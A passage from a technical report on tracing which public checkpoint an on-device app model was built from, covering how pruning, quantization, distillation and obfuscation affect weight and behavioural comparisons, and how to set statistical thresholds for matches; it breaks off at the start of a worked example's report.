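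Removing a channel also removes an input from the next layer, which has lost channels of its own. The investigator therefore deletes the same inputs from the candidate's second layer, pairs that layer's channels, and continues through the network. MobileNet's single-channel 3 × 3 filters have only nine weights each, too few to match reliably, but they follow the order of the previous layer's channels, so the investigator can reuse that layer's pairing.

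A pruning tool normally leaves the surviving channels in their original order. If the 24 channels pair with the candidate's channels 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on, always increasing, this is in itself strong evidence that the model came from the candidate, because a random pairing would be in increasing order only about once in 6 × 10²³ times.

A narrow network may have been pruned, or it may come from one of the reduced-width MobileNets that Google publishes. If every layer is narrower by about the same factor, the reduced-width checkpoints are the first ones to try. Uneven reductions are more likely to come from pruning.

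### Distillation

When Li and colleagues distilled a model (the teacher) into a new network (the student), they trained the student mainly to reduce

label error + 5 × difference between the student's and the teacher's features.

Each student started from random weights. The teacher affects this formula only through its features, so the formula does not favor weights similar to the teacher's. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same features, and the random start largely determines which set the student reaches.

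Matching features during distillation partly aligns the student's channels with the teacher's. If training compares channel 17 of the student with channel 17 of the teacher, the two learn to respond to similar things. This applies only where training makes the comparison, and the layers in between can arrange their channels freely. Training that uses only the teacher's final outputs doesn't constrain the internal channels at all. The student can also have a different architecture, which leaves no corresponding layers to compare.

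*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measures this in GPT-2, a language model, with a score for shared weight ancestry. Distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teacher. The distillation was fairly mild, raising agreement between the teacher's and students' top answers by only 1.4 percentage points, but the result fits the expectation that imitation alone doesn't make the weights similar.

Some distilled models start from an existing model's weights. DistilBERT began with some of BERT's layers, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained them on another model's answers. *Who Built This Model?* compared the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the main score was still at least 0.999. For such a model, comparing weights identifies the starting checkpoint but not the teacher that supplied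 the answers.

### The ModelReuse benchmark

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called ModelReuse to test how well different methods recognise related image classifiers after these changes. It contains 114 models. Two are public ImageNet checkpoints, one of ResNet18 and one of MobileNetV2. The researchers retrained each of them on pictures of flowers and of dogs, tuning the last 10%, the last 50% or all of the layers, which gave 12 retrained models. They then changed each of the 12 in six ways:

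| Change | New models |
|---|---|
| Zeroing 20%, 50% or 80% of the weights, then fine-tuning | 36 |
| 8-bit quantization | 12 |
| Distillation into the same architecture, using features | 12 |
| Training the other architecture on the model's outputs ("stealing") | 12 |

The remaining 28 models come from networks trained from scratch and serve as unrelated references.

These models form 144 related pairs. In 84, one model comes directly from the other. Each of the other 60 consists of a public checkpoint and a model that the researchers retrained and then pruned, quantized or distilled, which is closer to what an app investigator faces. Each related pair is tested against 71 reference pairs, in which an unrelated model replaces one of the two. A method is correct only if it scores the related pair above all 71, so random scores would succeed about 1.4% of the time.

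The benchmark compares ModelDiff with three simpler methods. ModelDiff measures how similarly two models' outputs change when the same small changes are made to images. "Exact weights" is the share of layers that are identical in both models. "Features" is the average cosine similarity between the outputs of their last convolutional layers on ordinary images. "Label fingerprint" checks whether both models give the same labels to altered images, so it requires them to have the same classes.

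| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Exact weights | Features | Label fingerprint | ModelDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, last 10% of layers | 4 | 100% | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Retrained, last 50% | 4 | 100% | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Retrained, all layers | 4 | 0% | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Pruned by 20% | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned by 50% | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
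| Pruned by 80% | 12 | 0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Quantized | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distilled, same architecture | 12 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Copied through outputs, other architecture | 12 | not possible | not possible | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained and pruned | 36 | 0% | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Retrained and quantized | 12 | 66.7% | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Retrained and distilled | 12 | 0% | 50% | not possible | 100% |
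| Overall, as published | 144 | 21.2% | 90.9% | 73.6% | 91.7% |

The published overall figures for the three simpler methods exclude the pairs that those methods couldn't compare. Out of all 144 pairs, comparing exact weights gave the right answer for 28 (19.4%), comparing features for 120 (83.3%) and comparing label fingerprints for 53 (36.8%). ModelDiff gave the right answer for 132 (91.7%).

Matching exact weights fails after pruning partly because the researchers fine-tuned every pruned model. Fine-tuning changed even the weights that pruning had kept, so no layer remained identical to the original. Measuring how similar those weights were to the originals might have worked much better, but it wasn't among the published methods.

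#### Why identical weights survived quantization

The 100% for exact weights after quantization is surprising, since rounding normally leaves almost no layer identical. The probable explanation is that the researchers' code, *issta21-ModelDiff* (2021), makes the 8-bit models with PyTorch's `quantize_dynamic`. By default, it converts only linear layers and the layers of recurrent networks, according to the documentation page PyTorch's *quantize_dynamic*. The versions of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 in the code each have just one linear layer, the head, so all their convolutions would have kept their 32-bit weights.

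The documentation describes a later version of PyTorch than the one Li and colleagues used, but users have reported the same behaviour. In the forum thread *How could I quantize models recursively and load the quantized model*, a user specified that the function should convert the convolutions of a ResNet-50, but found that only the last linear layer had changed. babak_hss had the same problem with a small network in *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*. Someone replied that the function supported only linear layers and one type of recurrent layer.

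The code's function for comparing identical weights reads only convolutions, so it would have missed the rounded head. We can only infer that this function produced the published results, but the 66.7% is consistent with that. Four of the 12 quantized models came from fully fine-tuned networks, which shared no layers with the public checkpoint even before quantization. The other eight, or 66.7%, kept their frozen convolutions.

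If this explanation is right, the benchmark didn't test quantized backbones, and the 100% scores for features and ModelDiff also came from models with only a rounded head. Those scores would be weak evidence that either method works on a TFLite file in which every convolution has 8-bit weights, although there are good reasons to expect both to work after 8-bit rounding.

#### How hard the comparisons were

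The 71 references for each pair appear to be all the models outside the pair's own family. Each family has 43 models, a public checkpoint and the 42 made from it, which leaves 71 of the 114 models. Going by the code, only about 20 of these references have the same architecture as a typical related pair. None comes from a second public ImageNet checkpoint with that architecture.

The benchmark shows that ModelDiff can distinguish a descendant of MobileNetV2 from models based on ResNet18 and from networks trained from scratch on flowers or dogs. Choosing the right one of seven candidate MobileNetV2 checkpoints is harder, and the benchmark doesn't show how often ModelDiff would succeed.

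In the benchmark, ModelDiff still recognised MobileNetV2 models that had lost 80% of their weights, even though these models were poor classifiers. Label fingerprints missed a third of the models pruned this heavily.

#### Why imitation gave such different results

ModelDiff recognised every model distilled by imitating its teacher's features, but none copied by imitating its teacher's outputs. The copied models also had a different architecture from their teachers, so the failures could be due to the copying method, the change of architecture, or both. The code can also make copies that keep the teacher's architecture, which would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the evaluation skips those models.

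Li and colleagues consider copying a model through its outputs almost the same as training a new model, since the old one only labels the data. They found that ModelDiff could detect distilled models, but with a smaller gap between related and unrelated scores than for the other changes it detected. App developers who distil a large network usually want a smaller one with a different design, so the perfect score for distillation within one architecture may overstate how well identification works on real apps.

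The feature method may have scored 50% because it compares the end of the backbone, which the distillation code matches to the teacher's in ResNet18 but not in MobileNetV2. The code matches features at four points. In MobileNetV2, the default points leave out the last two blocks, although a note elsewhere in the code recommends a fifth point for this network. Half of the distilled models are MobileNetV2s, so the method may have succeeded on all the ResNets and failed on all the MobileNets. The paper gives no breakdown by architecture that would confirm this.

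### Newer tests with fewer bits and heavier pruning

Recent studies have tested stronger compression, mostly on language models. *Who Built This Model?* quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and 4 bits and, separately, zeroed 10% to 30% of its weights. The main score for shared ancestry stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 in every test. A second measure, which compares the finer structure of the weight matrices, was more sensitive. One of its values fell from 0.947 at 8 bits to 0.357 at 4 bits, and the measure also declined with stronger pruning.

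This pattern makes sense if rounding errors obscure the small details of a matrix before they affect its main directions. An investigator could take a high main score as evidence of the family but treat the second measure with caution, because a low value there might come from 4-bit rounding rather than a different parent.

*Training Leaves Traces* reports lineage scores of at least 0.996 for GPT-2 after quantization and at least 0.855 after pruning or fine-tuning, compared with about 0.002 after distillation. These results come from only three original models. The study also includes small networks trained on artificial data, with 10% to 85% of the weights removed or each weight quantized to as few as 16 levels (4 bits).

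*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tests several fingerprints on language models quantized with GPTQ. ICS, a weight-based score, held up on most models but became unstable on OLMo-2-7b. REEF, which compares features, stayed relatively high, but it also gives high scores to some unrelated models, so a high REEF score isn't a safe way to confirm a match.

The same study includes three models made by removing whole structures from Llama-2-7B. The first was only pruned, the second (Sheared-Llama) also had further general training, and the third was then fine-tuned on conversations. Testing all three is useful because pruning and later training can each weaken the evidence.

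*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* tests weight pruning on image classifiers from the ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 families. Its lineage test became less accurate as pruning increased, but the classifiers remained fairly recognisable under moderate pruning. Beyond 50% pruning, the classifiers' own accuracy dropped sharply. Like the heavily pruned MobileNets in ModelReuse, they stopped being useful before all signs of their origin had disappeared. Developers have little reason to ship such models, so mild or moderate pruning is more relevant to apps.

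None of these studies measured accuracy on files converted for phones. Li and colleagues ran ModelDiff on 35 TFLite models from real apps, but nobody knew the true base models. The 4-bit results are for Qwen2.5-7B, which is about 2,000 times the size of MobileNetV2, and a small convolutional network may respond differently to quantization. A proper test would retrain several MobileNet checkpoints, convert them with Google's tools at different precisions, and try to identify each one from the converted file.

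Until someone publishes such a test, the expectations for phone files rest partly on the arithmetic of each change and partly on experiments with other formats:

| Change | Layer structure | Identical weights | Graded weight similarity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding after training | Same main layers, different data types | Lost, but frozen layers match if the investigator rounds the candidate too | Almost unchanged | Usually almost unchanged |
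| 4-bit rounding after training | Same main layers, different data types | As at 8 bits, but lightly retrained layers may match too | Cosine stays high, finer measures can fall sharply | Probably similar, with larger errors |
| Training with simulated quantization | Same main layers, different data types | Lost in every retrained layer | Usually high | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning |
| Zeroed weights | Unchanged | Survivors match until the developer retrains them | Falls as more weights go, so compare the survivors | ModelDiff works even at 80%, labels less reliably |
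| Removed channels | Narrower layers | Survivors match after pairing, until the developer retrains them | Useful after pairing the channels | Probably survives mild pruning |
| Distillation using features | May be completely different | None expected | Near the level for unrelated models | ModelDiff works within one architecture |
| Distillation using outputs only | May be completely different | None expected | Near the level for unrelated models | ModelDiff failed when the architecture also changed |

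## What developers can do to hide the base model

Compression obscures a model's origin unintentionally, but developers may also hide it deliberately. Most protections conceal the model's names, structure or weights but don't change its answers, so an investigator who can run the app can usually still test for the base model's behavioural fingerprint.

### Neutral names and encryption

The easiest measure is to give the file and its layers neutral names. Huang and colleagues give the example of `mobilenet.letgo.v1_1.0_224_quant.v7.tflite`, a name that suggests the public model's architecture, width, input size and quantization. A neutral name removes this hint without affecting speed, size or accuracy, but it leaves the layer shapes, weights and behaviour unchanged.

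Encrypting the model file hides the names, structure and weights in storage, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, describes several tools that copy the decrypted model from memory. Encryption is therefore better at stopping automatic scans of app files than someone who studies one app closely, though unusual encryption schemes can still make the copying difficult.

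One system in the survey, MMGuard, ties a model to a particular app so that a stolen copy gives poor answers elsewhere. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and slowed the model's start-up by 50% to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. It is meant to prevent reuse, and it still has to recover the correct weights when the genuine app runs.

### Changing the structure and the weights

In their 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues advise developers to change both the structure and the weights of a public model as much as possible. They did not test this advice, but their attack on ten app models gives it some support. Pictures designed to fool the right base model also fooled the app model 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for pictures designed to fool a randomly chosen public model. Attacks using the base model succeeded 57% of the time on the skin-cancer model, which had the highest weight similarity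 of the ten, but only 4% of the time on the fruit model, which had the lowest.

This is evidence about attacks, not identification. The search had matched the fruit model to a MobileNet despite its low weight similarity. The experiment also can't show how many heavily changed models the search missed, because all ten models came from the group it had matched.

Heavier retraining removes exact weight matches but leaves the architecture unchanged, and the weights usually stay close enough to the originals for an investigator to recognise the base model. Retraining this heavily can also damage the model, as it often did with the language models that LLMPrint missed.

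Changing the structure has a drawback too, because trained weights fit only the layers they were trained for. A developer who replaces many layers loses much of what made the public model useful.

A developer who trains a model from scratch has no base model to hide. The architecture may still match a public one, but the weights and the behavioural fingerprint won't. Training from scratch takes far more data, however. A small set of photos is enough in TensorFlow's cat-and-dog tutorial only because the checkpoint was already trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues cite an expensive example, XLNet, a language model that Google researchers trained on over 120 GB of data with 512 specialised chips. A phone-sized network needs much less computing, but collecting and labelling the pictures may still cost more than the app is worth.

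### How well obfuscation hides a public model

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the 2021 advice. Its tool disguises a model's structure and weights instead of changing them. It renames the layers, moves the weights from the model file into program code, records false output shapes, and adds connections and layers that don't affect the answer. The app includes a modified TFLite runtime that ignores the false information.

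The researchers ran Huang and Chen's search on ten models and counted how often it found the right public model:

| Protection | Public models found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Random layer names | 8 |
| False output shapes | 8 |
| Extra connections | 8 |
| Extra layers | 8 |
| Weights moved out of the file | 2 |
| All five together | 0 |

Moving the weights was the only measure that helped by itself. Zhou and colleagues explain that the search uses both structure and weights, so a developer has to disguise both to defeat it. This agrees with the 2021 advice.

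However, eight of the ten models came directly from TensorFlow Hub, so the experiment mostly tested how well the tool hides unmodified public models. The researchers also counted a result as correct if it had the right structure, which would not be enough to identify the checkpoint. The result for random names is puzzling because Huang and Chen's published layer codes include the layer names, so renaming should have prevented every match. The version in this test probably compared layers more loosely.

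The tool also made layer graph comparisons less reliable. When it added 30 connections and 30 layers, the average similarity between a protected model and its original fell to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. MiDaS, a large network that estimates distances in pictures, still scored 0.92, but this is weak evidence of its identity because the unprotected MiDaS scored 0.94 against MNASNet, a different network.

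The ten protected models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% more time and 20% more memory. The main drawback was size, because the runtime needs new code for each renamed layer. For MobileNet, the model file shrank by 10.3 MB but the runtime grew by 19.6 MB, a net increase of 9.3 MB. Across the ten models, the increase ranged from 3.2 to 59.8 MB.

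### What a running model reveals

A disguised file still has to produce the correct output, and a year later some of the same researchers used this to undo their own protection. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed the runtime as it ran the protected models. They recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly named 98.39% of the layers, with the analysis taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

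Their new tool, DynaMO, keeps some weights altered even while the model runs, and later layers correct the effect on the answer. The same analysis then recovered only 52.52% of the weights and named 57.60% of the layers. On average, the outputs differed from the originals by about one part in seven million. The table shows the average costs, with times from a Xiaomi phone:

| Version | Time for 1,000 inputs | Memory |
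|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 73.9 seconds | 58.4 MB |
| ModelObfuscator | 74.3 seconds | 72.8 MB |
| DynaMO | 74.8 seconds | 74.8 MB |

DynaMO protects better against theft than against identification. A thief who wants a working copy needs the whole model, but one large layer of trained weights that matches a public checkpoint is enough to link the app's model to that checkpoint. If the developer froze the backbone, the 52.52% of weights that remain recoverable could easily include such a layer.

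The method also depends on the original weights being secret. Zhou and colleagues say that the altered weights are hard to detect unless an attacker knows the originals. If an app model has a public base, anyone can get the original values of its frozen weights. The recovery score doesn't show how much this matters, because it counts a set of weights as hidden if even one number is off by more than 0.0001. Altered weights could count as hidden and still closely resemble the base.

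Chunyang Chen worked on the obfuscation tools and on the 2021 and 2022 papers about finding base models. A test by an independent group, using several checkpoints that share an architecture, would be more convincing.

### Compiling the model into the app

A developer can also compile the model into the app instead of shipping it as a separate file. CustomDLCoder, described in the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, converts the model to C or C++ code for this purpose. A scan for TFLite files then finds nothing, and the layer names and readable graph are gone.

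A compiled program still contains the model's calculations and weights. NeuroDeX recovered nearly all the layer types from common compiled networks, but did less well on quantized ones. The survey also describes REDLC, a tool that rebuilds trainable models from programs compiled with TVM. Compilation therefore makes identification slower and more specialised, but it doesn't remove the evidence. It also means the developer has to generate, test and ship native code instead of a standard model file.

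### Keeping layers in protected hardware

Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the device. If the whole model runs there, an investigator cannot read its structure or weights even during use, and has to rely on its outputs.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports slowdowns of up to 50 times from this approach. Some newer systems are much faster. According to the 2026 survey, TZ-LLM, a system for language models, took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and 1.3% to 4.9% longer for later ones. But phones still lack a widely used system for protecting any model this way. Simpler devices may not have room for a protected model, since they have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

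The labels an app returns may be enough to identify a frozen backbone, even if the developer hides the scores. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular apps and found that all of them returned only a label. Chen and colleagues' test, which uses paired pictures, needs only the label, though it is less informative without scores.

Because full protection is slow, many designs put only part of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested several, including these four:

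| Design | Inside the TEE | Outside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last classification layer | The whole backbone |
| Serdab | The first four layers | All later layers |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the ReLU layers | The other 99% of weights |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | The other 80%, with rescaled weights |

All four methods leave most of the backbone unprotected. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who knew the public base model could copy partly protected models almost as well as models with no protection.

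Newer designs choose the protected part more carefully. *TensorShield* (2025) protects only the tensors that matter most to the model's decisions, and the survey reports that it runs up to 25.35 times faster than earlier TEE methods. NNSplitter protects just 0.002% of the weights, but without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. Someone who steals the unprotected weights gets a nearly useless model, but those weights may identify the base model as clearly as before.

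Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, a design that leaves the base model visible on purpose. It runs an unchanged public backbone outside the TEE and keeps small, privately trained additions inside. They report the same protection as running the whole model in the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the computation needed by other designs that run only part of the model there. They tested attacks that copy the model or find out what data it was trained on, but not pictures altered to fool the backbone. Their results still suggest that a developer can protect their own work without hiding the public model.

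### When concealment hinders an audit

A protection that stops attackers from finding the base model can also stop a licence owner or a security team from doing so. Huang and colleagues (2021) recommend encryption to protect the owners of models, but also warn that some developers may illegally copy or retrain other people's models. If such a developer encrypts the result, the real owner will find it harder to recognise.

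Concealment may hinder auditors more than attackers. An attacker often has one target and can work on it for hours, so a few extra minutes of analysis make little difference. A security team looking for every app built on a flawed checkpoint may have to scan tens of thousands of files, and an automatic scan will miss the ones it can't read. Obfuscation doesn't change the model's behaviour, so any backdoor inherited from the base model remains.

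Hiding the base still has some value against attackers, as the difference between 23% and 7% in the 2021 attack shows. But attackers can also train a substitute model on the app model's answers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ModelObfuscator doesn't prevent this.

Owners can make their models easier to recognise by adding a watermark, which is a particular response to special inputs that copies of the model should also give. THEMIS adds watermarks to finished phone models. The 2026 survey reports that THEMIS succeeded over 80% of the time, but reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% when the labels were unavailable. Converting the model to another format, or changing how the app handles its inputs and outputs, may make the watermark unreadable. Security teams also can't use watermarks to find apps built on an unmarked checkpoint.

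### Disclosing the base model to a trusted party

A developer can keep the base model out of public view and still disclose it in confidence to an app store, a regulator or an independent auditor. The developer could do this with a bill of materials for AI components, which lists the models and data that went into a product. For an app model, the list could include the base model's publisher, exact version, file hash and licence, and the layers the developer retrained.

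If researchers then found a backdoor in a public checkpoint, the holder could look up the checkpoint's hash and warn the developers of every app listed under it, including those with encrypted models. A licence owner could ask whether a product uses a particular checkpoint without seeing the product's weights, and someone with only the app would learn nothing new.

Disclosure would also make the technical check much easier. The auditor would have one named candidate instead of hundreds, and the developer could supply a readable copy of the app model and the conversion settings.

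A list alone would not catch a developer who lies, and someone who has copied a model illegally has a reason to leave that model off the list. Honest developers may also make mistakes, because they don't know which weights their software downloaded or because they started from a Hugging Face model whose own base is undocumented. So auditors would still need to compare some models themselves. The holder would also have to protect the list, because a leak would reveal the base models of all the listed apps.

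## Deciding whether a match is real

The highest-scoring candidate may still be wrong. The true base model may be missing from the list, a closely related model may score just as well, or an unrelated model may score high by chance.

### When the true base is missing

Chen and colleagues tested their paired-picture method on 126 classifiers whose base model was on their list and 54 for which the correct answer was "no match". Of the 54, 18 used the backbone of GoogLeNet, an image network that they left off the list. They trained the other 36 from scratch with the same layers as their AlexNet and ResNet18 classifiers.

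The method correctly found no match for 13 of the 18 GoogLeNet classifiers, whose base was missing from the candidates, and for 31 of the 36 classifiers trained from scratch. It named a wrong base for the other 10 of the 54 (18.5%). The classifiers trained from scratch are closer to the usual problem with apps, because they share a candidate's layers but none of its weights. The GoogLeNet classifiers all share one backbone, so their results are weak evidence about other missing bases.

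The effect of such an error rate depends on how often the base is missing from the list of candidates. Suppose an investigator tests 100 app models with a method that recognises every listed base but falsely matches 18.5% of models whose base is not listed. If the list includes the base of 90 app models, the investigator can expect about 92 matches, about two of them false. If it includes the base of only 20, about 15 of the roughly 35 matches will be false.

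Chen and colleagues also measure how clearly the winner stands out:

eccentricity = (highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of all the scores.

If the winner scores 0.84 and the other six candidates score between 0.08 and 0.15, the eccentricity is about 2.7. But a high value doesn't prove that the true base is on the list, because a sibling of a missing base can also score well above the other candidates. The winner can still be correct when the eccentricity is close to zero, since two nearly identical copies of the true base on the list will both score high.

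### When two candidates are related

An investigator who can read the weights can fairly easily tell apart separately trained checkpoints with the same architecture. Telling two public models apart is harder when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, as with the clean and backdoored checkpoints that Chen and colleagues could barely distinguish by their behaviour.

Weights can help here as well. Let A be the original checkpoint, B the public model made from it, and C the app model. The investigator can calculate how far C lies along the line from A to B:

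position = (C − A) · (B − A) / ‖B − A‖².

The position is 0 at A and 1 at B. If the developer started from B and training added a change e, then C = B + e and

position = 1 + e · (B − A) / ‖B − A‖².

The last term is close to zero if e points in an unrelated direction. For example, let A be (0.40, 0.10), B be (0.44, 0.10) and the app model C be (0.44, 0.16). C is only slightly closer to B (0.060) than to A (0.072), but its position is exactly 1, which is evidence that B is the parent.

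The calculation is less useful if the app's developer trained the model for a task like the one B was made for. Training from A could then move the weights towards B and give a position between 0 and 1. In that case, the investigator should report that the app model descends from A, possibly through B.

### Setting a threshold

The 0.8 threshold for structural similarity in the two app surveys came from experience with app models. But how similar unrelated models are depends on the architecture and task, so Li and colleagues consider a single threshold difficult to define. For ModelDiff, their method that compares models' outputs on altered pictures, they propose collecting reference models that resemble the app model but don't come from the candidate, such as networks trained from scratch on similar data or built on other public checkpoints. The threshold is the highest score that any of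 these reference models gets against the candidate.

Li and colleagues don't give a false-match rate for this rule, but one can be derived. Suppose the app model is unrelated to the candidate and exchangeable with k reference models, meaning that only chance distinguishes its score from theirs. Each of the k + 1 scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the app model scores above all the references is 1/(k + 1), or less if scores can tie.

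With two references, such as torchvision's two sets of MobileNetV2 weights, the probability of a false match can be as high as 33%. This upper limit falls to 5% with 19 references and 1% with 99, but few architectures have 99 independent public checkpoints. For weight comparisons, the investigator can create more references by shuffling the candidate's neurons. Using 999 shuffled copies lowers the limit to 0.1%.

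The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it gives 33% even if two references score 0.01 and 0.02 and the app model scores 0.95. The evidence in that case is clearly much stronger, but to quantify it, the investigator has to assume something about how the scores of unrelated models vary.

Exchangeability is also an assumption, and it is easy to violate. If the app model is an 8-bit flower classifier and the references are 32-bit dog classifiers, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to origin. Discarding a reference because it scored too high also violates exchangeability.

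#### Comparing the candidate with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the candidate parent with other possible parents, which they call control models. They give all the models the same random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious next word, and count how often each possible parent's next token matches the suspect's. They accept the candidate only if it matches significantly more often than every control does.

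The benchmarks covered more than 600 language models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can cause false matches and that poorly chosen controls make the test less reliable.

A statistically significant difference in agreement is also not enough to establish a match. Suppose ten unrelated control models agree with the suspect on 38% to 42% of prompts, and a candidate that is also unrelated agrees on 43%. The difference could easily be chance with 100 prompts. It would be highly significant with 100,000, but one of the 11 unrelated models has to be the closest. Using more prompts makes it clearer which model is closest, but we need more controls to judge whether that closeness is unusual.

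#### Practising on models with known bases

The investigator can also choose a threshold by testing it on models they retrained themselves. Chen and colleagues trained five clothing classifiers from each of their seven candidates. They then kept three randomly chosen candidates on the list, ran the method, and counted correct and false matches at different thresholds. They repeated this 20 times before choosing their minimum of 0.3.

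Removing candidates at random tests the method when the true base is missing. But the same method and threshold produced the 10 false matches, so a threshold that works well for clothing may do worse on other tasks. For a flower app, it would make sense to retrain the candidates on flowers, convert them with the app's likely settings, and remove each true base from the candidates in turn.

### The cost of comparing many candidates

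A small error rate for each comparison adds up over a long list. If each of n unrelated candidates has a 1% chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For the 91 TensorFlow Hub models in the 2021 app survey, this comes to about 60%. To keep the overall chance to 5%, the investigator can divide 5% by the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Chance of a false match at 1% each | Limit per candidate for 5% overall | References needed per candidate |
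|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 19 |
| 7 | 6.8% | 0.71% | 139 |
| 91 | 60% | 0.055% | 1,819 |

The last column applies when the investigator uses the highest reference score as the threshold. Real comparisons are rarely independent, because related candidates tend to score alike, so the true chance may be lower than in the second column. Dividing the limit is safe whether or not the comparisons are independent, because the chance of at least one false match can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

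It therefore helps to narrow the list by layer structure before comparing behaviour. If only seven of the 91 candidates have the right layers, the other 84 can't produce a false match later. False matches are much less of a concern when comparing weights, because identical weights are extremely unlikely to occur by chance, even in 91 comparisons.

A security team has the same problem when it compares one flawed checkpoint with many apps. A 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated app models. That may be acceptable if the team checks each alarm by comparing weights. A licence owner who might sue a developer needs a much lower rate.

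### Returning several possible ancestors

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to return every likely ancestor instead of a single best match. This suits models derived in several steps, because both the original checkpoint and an intermediate version are correct answers.

One test gives the suspect model and all the candidates the same prompts and measures the distance between the suspect's response and each candidate's. It then finds the candidate that is closest to the suspect compared with the average for the whole list. To check whether that candidate stands out by chance, the test shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, repeats this 1,000 times, and counts how often some candidate stands out at least as much. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, the test moves the closest candidate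 to the set of likely ancestors and repeats the process with the remaining candidates until none stands out.

The researchers built their benchmark from 455 language models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had an average of 2.1 models. On another benchmark, they compared the method with tests that judge each candidate separately. Those tests increasingly reported a parent when none was listed as the number of candidates grew. With 50 candidates, REEF, which compares features, apparently cleared only about one in ten models with no listed parent. (The paper calls this figure recall, but its explanation is about false alarms.)

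#### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains all the true ancestors with at least 95% probability. The proof requires the investigator to sample prompts independently, and it excludes candidates that always give identical outputs. Recovering exactly the right set also requires every ancestor to be closer to the suspect than every unrelated model is. Halving this gap means that about four times as many prompts are needed to detect it. In the experiments, performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors.

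The 5% limits how often the method adds another candidate when all the remaining ones are equally far from the suspect. With a limited number of prompts, this is not the same as the chance of missing an ancestor. The method misses an ancestor when the evidence is too weak to distinguish it from the other candidates. In the experiments, raising the limit above 5% helped the method find more ancestors but made the candidate sets slightly larger.

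Unrelated candidates may not be equally far from the suspect either. Among image networks, a MobileNetV2 from another publisher might well respond more like the app model than VGG19 does, and with enough inputs, the test could treat this small difference as a sign of ancestry. The published results don't show this problem. When no ancestor was listed, the p-value averaged above 0.85, whereas exactly equal distances would give an average of about 0.5, so the test seems to have been more cautious than the theory predicts.

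The list must also include some unrelated models. If every candidate were equally closely related to the app model, none would stand out and the set would be empty.

The method works with any similarity score computed separately for each input, so an investigator could use pictures instead of prompts. However, Qiu and colleagues tested it only on language models.

### A constructed case

Suppose an investigator extracts an 8-bit TFLite model that sorts photos into five kinds of flower. The investigator compares it with two candidates, the Keras and torchvision checkpoints of MobileNetV2 at width 1.0, and with ResNet18, an unrelated network. The counts of matching layer shapes below follow from the architectures. The other results are invented to show how the evidence fits together.

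| Comparison with the app model | Keras MobileNetV2 | Torchvision MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone convolutions with the same shape | 52 of 52 | 52 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Convolutions with the same 8-bit integers | 34 of 52 | 0 of 52 | not comparable |
| Cosine in the other large convolutions | 0.94 to 0.99 | −0.02 to 0.02 | not comparable |
| Picture pairs with the same label | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
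| The same, after shuffling the pairs | 61 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 53 of 100 |

The layer shapes identify the architecture as MobileNetV2 and rule out ResNet18, but they fit both MobileNetV2 checkpoints equally well.

To compare weights, the investigator converts both checkpoints to 8 bits in the same way as the app model. The app model's first 34 convolutions have the same integers as the Keras checkpoint. The other 18 differ, but their cosine similarities to that checkpoint are high, as expected after fine-tuning. TensorFlow's tutorial should produce this pattern because it freezes the first 100 Keras layers, which contain 34 convolutions. The large layers' cosine similarities to the torchvision checkpoint are close to zero, as they would be for an unrelated checkpoint.

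The behavioural test, which uses Chen and colleagues' paired pictures, seems to contradict the weights. Torchvision scores highest at 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.3 for five classes.

This score is misleading because the app model labels most of the everyday photos and synthetic pictures "daisy". Shuffling torchvision's pairs lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.79, while shuffling the Keras checkpoint's pairs lowers it from 0.78 to 0.61. The Keras pairs therefore share something that affects the app model's output. If 79 of torchvision's 80 matches are labelled "daisy", only one remains after removing the most common label, far short of the seven that Chen and colleagues require.

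The investigator could report the result like this:

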